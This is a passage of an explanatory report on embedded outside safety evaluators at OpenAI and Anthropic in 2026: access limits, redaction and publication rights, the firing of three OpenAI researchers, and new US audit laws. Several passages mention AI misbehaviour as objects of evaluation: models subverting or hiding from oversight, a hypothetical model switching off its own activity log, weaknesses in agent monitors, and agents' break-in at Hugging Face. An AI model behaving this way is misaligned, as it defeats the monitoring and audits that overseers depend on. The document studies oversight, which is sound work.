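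Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work, and the description supports that view. There is nothing wrong with such work. A company that can see inside its models while they train can fix them more easily, and Goodfire may well prevent more harm this way than by writing a report. But OpenAI announced Goodfire alongside three organisations whose job is to check claims. If Goodfire helps repair a training run in January and assesses the same run in March, it will be assessing its own repair, which makes it a second party in the terms used for the hiring tool at the start.

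Goodfire's financial interests complicate its position further. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought. The refusal is decent evidence that Goodfire's owners care about remaining separate, but they may still hope for another approach of that size, which might give Goodfire a reason to flatter OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, is also an investor in Goodfire, which might give it a reason to embarrass OpenAI. Readers can't assume that these incentives cancel out.

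OpenAI could solve most of this by describing Goodfire as a technical partner and asking another evaluator to assess any run Goodfire worked on.

### Is OpenAI's pilot "employee-like"?

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the evaluators had very narrow access and only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

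The rule about approved colleagues deserves more criticism than the lack of Slack access. Under Apollo's terms, an evaluator approached by an employee who is not on the approved list must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The rule is likely to most affect employees with something unwelcome to report, such as a manager ignoring a warning, because they will hesitate to talk if the company hears of the conversation first. Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or evidence of its own, before it can publish what it learned from staff.

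OpenAI has answered part of this, telling NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and that there is a procedure for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Some procedure of this kind is reasonable, because employees may be mistaken or may reveal secrets unrelated to safety. But a company can protect its secrets by checking a report before publication, without knowing in advance who is talking to whom.

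OpenAI also pointed out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and said it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This doesn't contradict the complaint, because access can be deep in a few places and still be nothing like an employee's.

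The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce had reason to be polite about OpenAI, its host, but wrote that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) indicates this limitation in its title. Mowshowitz reaches the same verdict but welcomes the pilot, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it and the evaluators are credible. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Whether the pilot is a retreat or a first step depends on what follows. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

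### Apollo's complaint in December

The argument intensified after work began. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of what it thinks an embedded evaluation needs to be credible. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might rule out any firm conclusion.

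OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports.

If Meinke is right, most of the assessment is impossible. Records from one part of one model's training can help test Apollo's first claim, that training did not reward subversion, but only for that part. They provide very little evidence about the third claim, which concerns how models behaved during internal use. Even the first claim would remain largely untested. Suppose a model goes through five stages of training, and a badly designed reward in one of them teaches it to hide what it is doing. An evaluator who sees only one stage, chosen by someone who doesn't know where the fault lies, has a one-in-five chance of seeing the faulty one. If Apollo then reported that it had found no problem, a careless reader would take this as a verdict on OpenAI's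 models in general.

Meinke's description is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's November announcement. For the first stage alone, OpenAI promised selected public and unreleased models, in the plural, along with training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. But the words "selected" and "relevant" give OpenAI wide discretion over what to provide. OpenAI had also limited METR's first assessment to a single training run, openly and with METR's agreement, so it may have thought a similar limit for Apollo was normal.

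Outsiders can't tell which side has described the agreement correctly, but the two sides could settle the question by publishing the scope clause and a list of what Apollo requested and received. Transluce has already said it will publish such a list for its own pilot. Every later agreement should require one, because otherwise these disputes are argued on social media, where the evaluator risks losing its access by speaking.

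Apollo had foreseen this problem in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written six weeks before the pilot was announced. It warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. Apollo still accepted OpenAI's terms, after securing the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That decision was defensible. If Apollo had refused, it would have kept its standards, but it would have learned nothing and the public would not have heard how OpenAI interpreted the scope.

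Apollo's complaint is also mildly reassuring about capture, because Apollo had worked with OpenAI on research before and still criticised the company publicly within three weeks of the announcement. But capture happens slowly, so this is too early to look for it.

### METR's first findings at Anthropic

METR's team at Anthropic produced results sooner. On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, the team published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. NPR describes the report as covering Anthropic's use of AI to significantly speed up model development. The report made people in the field worry about *recursive self-improvement*, the stage at which AI systems build more powerful successors without human help. Some of these people called for new regulation.

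An auditor can hardly answer this question from outside. Testing a model through a chat window can show what it can do, but its effect on research depends on which tasks staff give it, how often they have to redo its work and how much faster their projects finish. In the spring, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of 16 employees on much the same subject, and now METR's own staff could investigate from inside.

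In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but did not say that they had. An early-warning threshold is meant to prompt action before anyone is sure, so reasonable doubt about whether it has been crossed matters more than doubt about an ordinary finding.

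However, METR's review did not appear until 113 days after the date it applied to. By then its doubt about the July models was mostly of historical interest, although the companion assessment covered October. An evaluator working permanently inside the company could raise such a doubt within days, which is a better argument for continuous embedding than anything in the companies' pledges.

METR had inside access but wrote that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

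METR disagreed with its host, Anthropic, on an important point. This is weak evidence that embedded evaluators don't simply adopt the company's view, because it comes from one team in its first weeks there. METR had also criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, before it was embedded, so the disagreement may have more to do with METR than with embedding.

In October, the EconoTimes report on METR's access quoted Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment unless they are given the same access. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

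## October to December 2026: what evaluators may publish

An evaluator inside an AI company learns a lot that the company wants to keep confidential, so someone has to decide how much of it goes into the public report. In November, METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about the pace of Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them.

Readers still learned that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was, by October, probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The team added that it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

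Readers could see part of the basis for this. On a scale that combines many benchmarks, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. But under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A year's worth of progress at the old speed would take 11 months at 1.1 times that speed and about four months at 2.9 times. METR settled near two partly because of evidence that readers couldn't see, so a reader who suspects that the true figure is 1.1 can't check.

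The report also revealed a discrepancy between the public and private editions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa notes that in the public edition, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private edition, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic said there that the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording matters because it sounded sure that the pace had not doubled, which the private edition left open. Only someone who had read both editions could point this out.

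### How much could an evaluator publish?

Evaluators could publish nearly all their evidence, so that outside scientists could reach their own conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI in the summer, argues for getting as close to this as possible. Most of the autumn's agreements provide for a redacted report, which includes the conclusions but omits some of the evidence. A company could also publish a short summary with a verdict and almost no evidence, as HireVue did in a press release about its hiring software.

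Under more restrictive arrangements, the full report goes only to a board or a regulator. US bank examiners work this way, and the law generally forbids banks to publish the ratings examiners give them. Under the most restrictive arrangements, the findings are mainly for the company's own staff, as most of Goodfire's work at OpenAI will be.

Auditors already disagreed about disclosure in the 2021 survey, but a consultant's report on a hiring tool contained little information that could help a criminal or speed up a rival's research. Reports on frontier developers may contain both kinds of information.

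### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it does not share everything because some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

The first reason is easy to accept for a temporary redaction. When a METR employee found weaknesses in the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents, an attacker could have learned from a full description what those systems miss. Once the company has repaired a weakness, though, describing it is much less dangerous. A redaction made for this reason should therefore have an end date.

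Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, defended the November redactions in posts that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

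This argument is stronger than it first looks, because Anthropic had just urged the whole industry to slow down, and publishing a recipe for faster AI research would speed it up. But the recipe is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so an outsider can't tell which consideration decided a particular redaction. The argument also justifies withholding methods better than withholding measurements, since a rival learns more from how Anthropic sped up its experiments than from how much faster they became. Later in November OpenAI published figures on its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict text, which Mowshowitz welcomed as "an excellent sign". This shows that a developer can publish some measures of its own progress when it wants to.

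*Legal privilege* protects the confidential advice a company gets from its lawyers. Suppose OpenAI's lawyers write a memo on whether a break-in by its agents was illegal. In the US, showing the memo to outsiders can end that protection, and someone suing the company could then demand to read it. That is a fair reason to withhold the memo, perhaps even from the evaluator. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so it doesn't give OpenAI a good reason to withhold what the agents did.

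Staff may also speak more frankly if they don't expect a public report to quote them. And evaluators have to show that they can keep secrets, or no company will admit them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model and which developer made it, and they discuss it by codename. This reduces leaks, but it also means that few people at METR can check a colleague's reading of the evidence before the public sees the conclusion.

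### Reasons for publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that AI companies' claims on the subject are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. She therefore thinks evaluators should spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, much as scientists do. Outside researchers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

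She expects AI companies themselves to benefit. They need to know what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to try it on their own systems, but for social and legal reasons they rarely tell each other privately. They learn mainly from published papers and risk reports, which tend to leave out the practical detail.

Publication would also bring in scientists who don't work for any AI company. Cotra points out that these scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but have much less to gain from moving fast than a company's employees do. They might therefore be more willing than insiders to accept slower progress in exchange for safety.

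Her last argument is that requiring evaluators to show their evidence and methods makes weak work easier to spot. If METR investigated inside a company and published only a verdict, nobody could tell whether it had done the work well. A company could hire a friendly evaluator and get a verdict that looked just as good.

Cotra admits that nobody will achieve this completely. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had an appendix on its methods but left out METR's code and the prompts METR gave its AI assistants. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the events about as well as she can. That may be true of the evidence the investigators had, but OpenAI had limited the period they could examine, and publishing everything they saw would not make up for that limit.

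The November report strengthens her case. It is particularly important for more people to read evidence that leaves researchers at both METR and Anthropic unsure, but Anthropic's redactions meant that very few could.

If outside evaluators have the right to publish, a company also can't shelve their unfavorable results the way Amazon shelved an internal finding that its CV-screening tool was biased.

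### What the agreements allow

METR says it previously had to submit certain reports to companies for review and approval. That requirement did not apply to its study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information could be published, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

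Any of the four could also have left the study before approving the use of its information, without the public ever knowing it had taken part. Each could redact or anonymise information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

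METR acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good relations with these companies. It also said it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful author would drop a claim they couldn't defend, but holding back from contesting redactions to stay on good terms is harder to excuse. METR itself wanted clearer standards next time.

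Anthropic went further in October. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. It kept the power to require redactions. In September Amodei had reserved this power for security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, and said that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

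For the November assessment, however, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so this allowed broader redactions than Amodei's three categories suggest. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

Apollo Research will publish two reports on OpenAI, one on whether training rewards subversion and one on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

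A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish information based on these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms that it is correct (an *attestation*) or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can appeal these requests, like decisions about access, as far as the Safety and Security Committee. But its agreement forbids it to publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them.

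### The same finding under four agreements

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model switched off its own activity log in 40 of 20,000 tasks, and the transcripts leave little doubt that it did. An engineer then tells the evaluator that a manager had known about this for three weeks and let the training continue. The table shows what the public might learn if the company used all its rights but kept its promises.

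| Agreement | About the model | About the manager |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of four companies, early 2026 | That agents at an unnamed company did this, or nothing if the company withdrew | Only what the company approved |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's overall view of the risk, perhaps without the count or the transcripts | Perhaps that METR thought the response too slow, without the details |
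| Apollo at OpenAI | That a model attempted subversion, perhaps without the count or the transcripts | The full story if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo finds, say, a dated message; otherwise that OpenAI refused to attest |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Nothing, unless a released model has the same fault | Nothing tied to this model |

The rule on internal models harms the public most. Unreleased models did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the main argument for placing evaluators inside companies is that they can study models before release. A delay would be enough to protect OpenAI's plans for future products, which it has some reason to keep quiet. Transluce could hold back a result until the model's release or for six months, whichever came first. A ban that lasts as long as a model stays internal would permanently hide the faults of a model that OpenAI never released, perhaps because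 it was too dangerous.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so somebody outside OpenAI's management would at least see them. The committee could question the manager and ask why training continued. This is a real safeguard if the committee has the time and expertise to follow up. But the committee belongs to the board of the foundation behind OpenAI, so it isn't a substitute for a regulator, and it can't warn another developer whose model has the same fault.

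In METR's study of four companies, the private reports went to the companies they described. A company's management can fix a fault but has little reason to publicise that it was slow to fix it. Every evaluation agreement should therefore name a reader of the full report who doesn't answer to management. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be the obvious candidate.

### The right to say what is missing

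Apollo calls its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work *meta-transparency*. All three organisations now have some version of this right. Apollo was already using it in early December when, according to EconoTimes, it said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot.

Without the right, readers may seriously misunderstand a report that omits internal models. They may assume the evaluator found no problem, when it may have found one that it couldn't discuss.

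However, readers learn little from a bare notice that something is missing. Suppose that 10 of every 100 reports conceal a serious fault, and that all 10 carry a notice of an important redaction. Companies also have innocent secrets, so 30 of the other 90 reports carry the same notice. A reader who sees one should raise their estimate of the chance of a concealed fault from 10 per cent to 25 per cent (10 in 40). That is useful, but the suspicion would be wrong three times out of four, and a company with a fault to hide can point to all the harmless redactions.

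Evaluators can also publish their assessment of a developer's redactions. When Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the original and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. The March version of the review, METR (2026), discussed all five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted those labels but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had made the fifth redaction for public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought that disclosing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them.

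This is far more useful than a notice, because someone who has read the missing passage tells the reader how much it matters. In November METR again described what was missing, in a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some items were hard to describe without revealing them. METR repeated, but did not endorse, Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also said, in a remark Brinsa quotes, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

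Readers can use a thorough description to decide how much to discount a conclusion, but without the evidence itself they can't find a mistake that the evaluator missed. METR found Anthropic's miscounted survey answer in May because it could see how the company had followed up on the answers. METR also makes mistakes, and nobody can check its November report in the same way.

A second evaluator could close part of this gap. If Apollo or UK AISI read the evidence Anthropic removed and reported whether it supported METR's conclusions, the public would have two judgements to compare, and only a few more people would learn Anthropic's secrets.

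### Who decides what is sensitive?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks Amodei's plan failed by reserving the right to redact. He told Krywko that a company that does this in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards was unimpressed by the plan's promise not to remove findings for being unfavourable, and expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

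Chiodo goes too far. A company would have to withhold instructions for making weapons and details of unrepaired security flaws from an evaluator who could publish anything, so the evaluator would learn less. The August report on the Hugging Face break-in also suggests that the public can still learn a good deal when a company has some say over publication.

Edwards has found the weak point in Amodei's promise, which is that it concerns the company's motive, and nobody outside can observe that. If a training method made a model better at programming but also more deceptive, the finding would be unfavourable and the method proprietary, so Anthropic could remove the details without technically breaking its promise. Defining the categories more tightly would help a little, but somebody would still have to apply them, and at present the company does so first.

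When one side in a court case claims that a document is privileged, a judge can read it in private and decide whether the claim holds. An AI company and its evaluator could similarly agree in advance on an arbiter with the necessary clearance and technical knowledge to rule on disputed redactions within, say, two weeks. Transluce's route to the Safety and Security Committee comes closest to this, but an arbiter both sides chose would be more convincing. Companies may fear that an outsider would misjudge the value of a trade secret. They could limit that risk by giving the arbiter a narrow question, such as whether a shorter redaction would protect the same secret.

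### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Redaction affects what evaluators may pass on. In October three dismissals raised doubts about what employees would tell them in the first place.

On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that on 8 October the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to three oversight and advisory groups at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's full report.

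OpenAI answered the next day. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI had invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

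Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something they shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real rule more readily against people who annoy it. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to discuss individual employees. But it hasn't said publicly which information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders have no basis for choosing between the two accounts.

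Whoever is right about the dismissals, they give other OpenAI employees a reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. Those employees now know that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, and that he says nobody explained what he did wrong. The three wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", but they are hardly neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a count of employees who have become more guarded.

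Apollo's attestation rule could make this worse. To publish what an engineer said, Apollo must either find other evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if Apollo asks, OpenAI learns that somebody said it. Since OpenAI approves in advance whom Apollo may talk to, it might easily guess who. Apollo could protect its sources by looking for a document first, or by asking OpenAI to confirm a long list of statements at once, most of them taken from records.

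The rule guards against publishing an employee's mistake, but an evaluator can check a story as journalists do, without giving the company the first chance to identify the source.

OpenAI could also reassure its staff without reopening the three cases. It could publish its rules on what employees may tell an approved evaluator and promise not to punish anyone who follows them in good faith. The safe harbour clauses that some people want in evaluators' contracts would protect evaluators from lawsuits, but would not protect the employees who talk to them.

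In their letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI announced its four evaluators five weeks later, and Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The evaluators could soon supply better evidence about the dismissals' effect. If Apollo and METR recorded how many employees declined to talk to them, and published the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic side by side, a much higher refusal rate at OpenAI would be hard to explain without the dismissals.

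## 2026: who may audit, and whether companies act on the findings

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work on terms the companies agreed to voluntarily, but in 2026 some governments began to write their own rules. Illinois required yearly audits of frontier developers, California began to decide who may carry out official audits, and the White House got AI companies to agree to outside assessment. The new rules differ widely on who counts as an auditor, and most barely address what a company must do when an auditor finds something wrong.

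### Illinois: a compulsory audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Senate voted for the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an outside auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but doesn't need a licence. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other,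 but the company may pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

The auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, though the company may require the auditor to read this material on site and take no notes. The lead auditor signs the report, which names everyone who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they had. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

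The auditor's main task is to check whether the company follows its *frontier AI framework*, a document the company itself writes to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Suppose a framework promises that staff will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and that a senior manager will review the results before release. An auditor can check that both things happened. But if the framework doesn't specify which results would stop a release, the company could release a dangerous model and still pass. This is a realistic worry because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

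The law also seems to entitle the state's Attorney General only to a redacted report. But another clause exempts unredacted copies from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to have some. Illinois should clarify this before 2028, because an official who can't read the evidence will struggle to enforce the law.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a first fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so a bad public report would probably worry it more.

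### California: a register and a title

*SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes four earlier bills that lost an audit requirement in the legislature, including the one that became the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. Business groups had complained that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures and no system for governing auditors' conduct. The committee inferred that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards.

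That may be too generous to the business groups. When the legislature considered a commission to set such standards, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed that too unless legislators amended the bill. Its objection was reasonable, though, because the commission's seven members could hardly have known enough about medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI. The enacted law has no commission.

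California enacted two laws on 9 September. One of them, SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set the criteria for independent verification organisations. An applicant must explain its qualifications and the tests it proposes to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organisations over problems such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Companies don't have to hire one of these organisations. Their main incentive to do so is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. A company that wants an audit mainly for use in court has a reason to look for a lenient auditor, so the agency's power to suspend auditors is important.

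The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies contact details, any certifications, a short description of its services and an account of its procedures, but does not have to pass an exam.

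The code of conduct is stricter. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the auditee on the subject of the audit. Nobody on the team may seek or negotiate a job with the auditee during the audit. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules.

If the autumn's evaluations had been covered audits, these rules would have affected several of them. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic could not have taken part in METR's assessment of the company. Goodfire could not have audited a training run it had helped OpenAI repair. Accenture might also have been disqualified, because the law bars auditors with a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The Illinois law mentions only financial interests, so it would probably stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, one of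 its investors, but perhaps not Accenture, which is Anthropic's customer and business partner.

California's legislators also weakened a rule in AB 1405 that, in an earlier version, would have banned auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor can start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit is over. An auditor who expects to do that has much the same reason to be lenient as one who is already negotiating.

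California treats licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards as meeting the register's rules on independence and competence, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids regulating accountants twice, and they have long experience of checking whether a company follows its own procedures. But an accountant's licence is no evidence that they can tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

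### Virginia, Washington and Brussels

Virginia has asked a legislative commission, through HB 797, to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition. Connecticut is running a trial in which the state can approve up to five verification organisations, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes.

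As Desai describes the White House Accord of 29 September, the AI companies that agreed to it are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the response. This at least makes somebody responsible for following up, which the audit section of the Illinois law does not. But the accord does not define who counts as an auditor, so a company could choose METR, an accounting firm or a consultancy it already employs.

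The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for outside evaluation, but leaves developers and evaluators to argue over how much access is "appropriate".

| Measure | Who must have an audit | Who may do it | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A competent outsider with no financial interest | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | For official designation, organisations that meet the state's criteria | Criteria due by January 2028 |
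| California AB 1405 | Nobody | For covered audits, registered auditors only | Register due by January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Under study | Possible bill in early 2027 |
| White House Accord | Companies that agreed to it | Not defined | Released September 2026 |

Two federal proposals would go further by having the government license verification organisations, which would assess large frontier developers twice a year. One proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect these organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would protect even careless auditors, who are a more common danger than corrupt ones, although auditors might need some protection from a company that sues over every unwelcome report.

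Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). On the current timetable, the first compulsory state audits start in 2028, so 2027 will mostly be spent writing rules.

### Should the state do the auditing?

Most of these measures assume that private organisations will do the work. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) questioned that assumption in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They compared nine systems of auditing, mostly in the US, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For each, they estimated how uncertain and severe the risks were, how hard it was to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information was. They combined these estimates into a measure of how critical the audit was, then compared it with how much of the work public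 bodies did themselves.

Public bodies did more of the auditing where audits were more critical and a few companies dominated the market. Government staff are closely involved in auditing aircraft and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Private parties do most radio device checks because there are too many devices for a public body to test and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

From this Stein and colleagues derived three steps for choosing an auditor. The first is to ask whether the audit is critical enough to need someone the auditee didn't choose. The next is to ask who has the skills, staff and access, or could build them up efficiently. The last is to match the auditor to the answers. For frontier AI, this gives a division of labour:

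| Audit | Suitable auditor | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company follow its procedures? | Private firms under public oversight | Other industries have mature methods |
| Can outsiders steal its models or data? | Mostly private firms under public oversight | Many firms have the skills |
| How does the model score on standard black-box tests? | Private firms under public oversight | The tests reveal little sensitive information |
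| Can experts with deep access get the model to do something catastrophic? | A public body or experts it appoints | The risks are severe and the findings could help attackers |

Companies already choose their own private auditors for the first kind of work, and the Illinois audit is mostly that kind. But no state law yet assigns the last kind to a public body. In the US, the deepest tests of frontier models still depend mostly on invitations from the developers.

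The argument for public bodies is that they don't need the auditee's business and can hold security clearances. Their main weakness is staffing. Stein and colleagues estimated that auditing a single threat could take up to a dozen people and that a jurisdiction the size of the US would need hundreds. UK AISI is the closest to that staffing level so far. Governments also compete with AI companies for experts.

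These conclusions depend on how well the nine systems work, which Stein and colleagues did not measure. Following an existing theory of governance, they assumed that a system works well when the auditor suits the risk. But a regulator might audit aircraft itself for historical reasons, or do it badly. Some of the measures are crude, such as counting news search results to estimate public concern, and the staffing estimates assumed an AI industry the size it was in 2024. The division of labour in the table is sensible, but it rests more on the reasoning about each task than on the nine cases.

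In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht instead wants evaluators to be ordinary profit-making firms that sell a technical service. State institutes or civil society groups would hire them and decide what they test. Many evaluators now also campaign for evaluations, and Leicht thinks they face pressure to produce frightening findings that attract attention. His plan would separate the people who run the tests from those who argue for laws requiring them.

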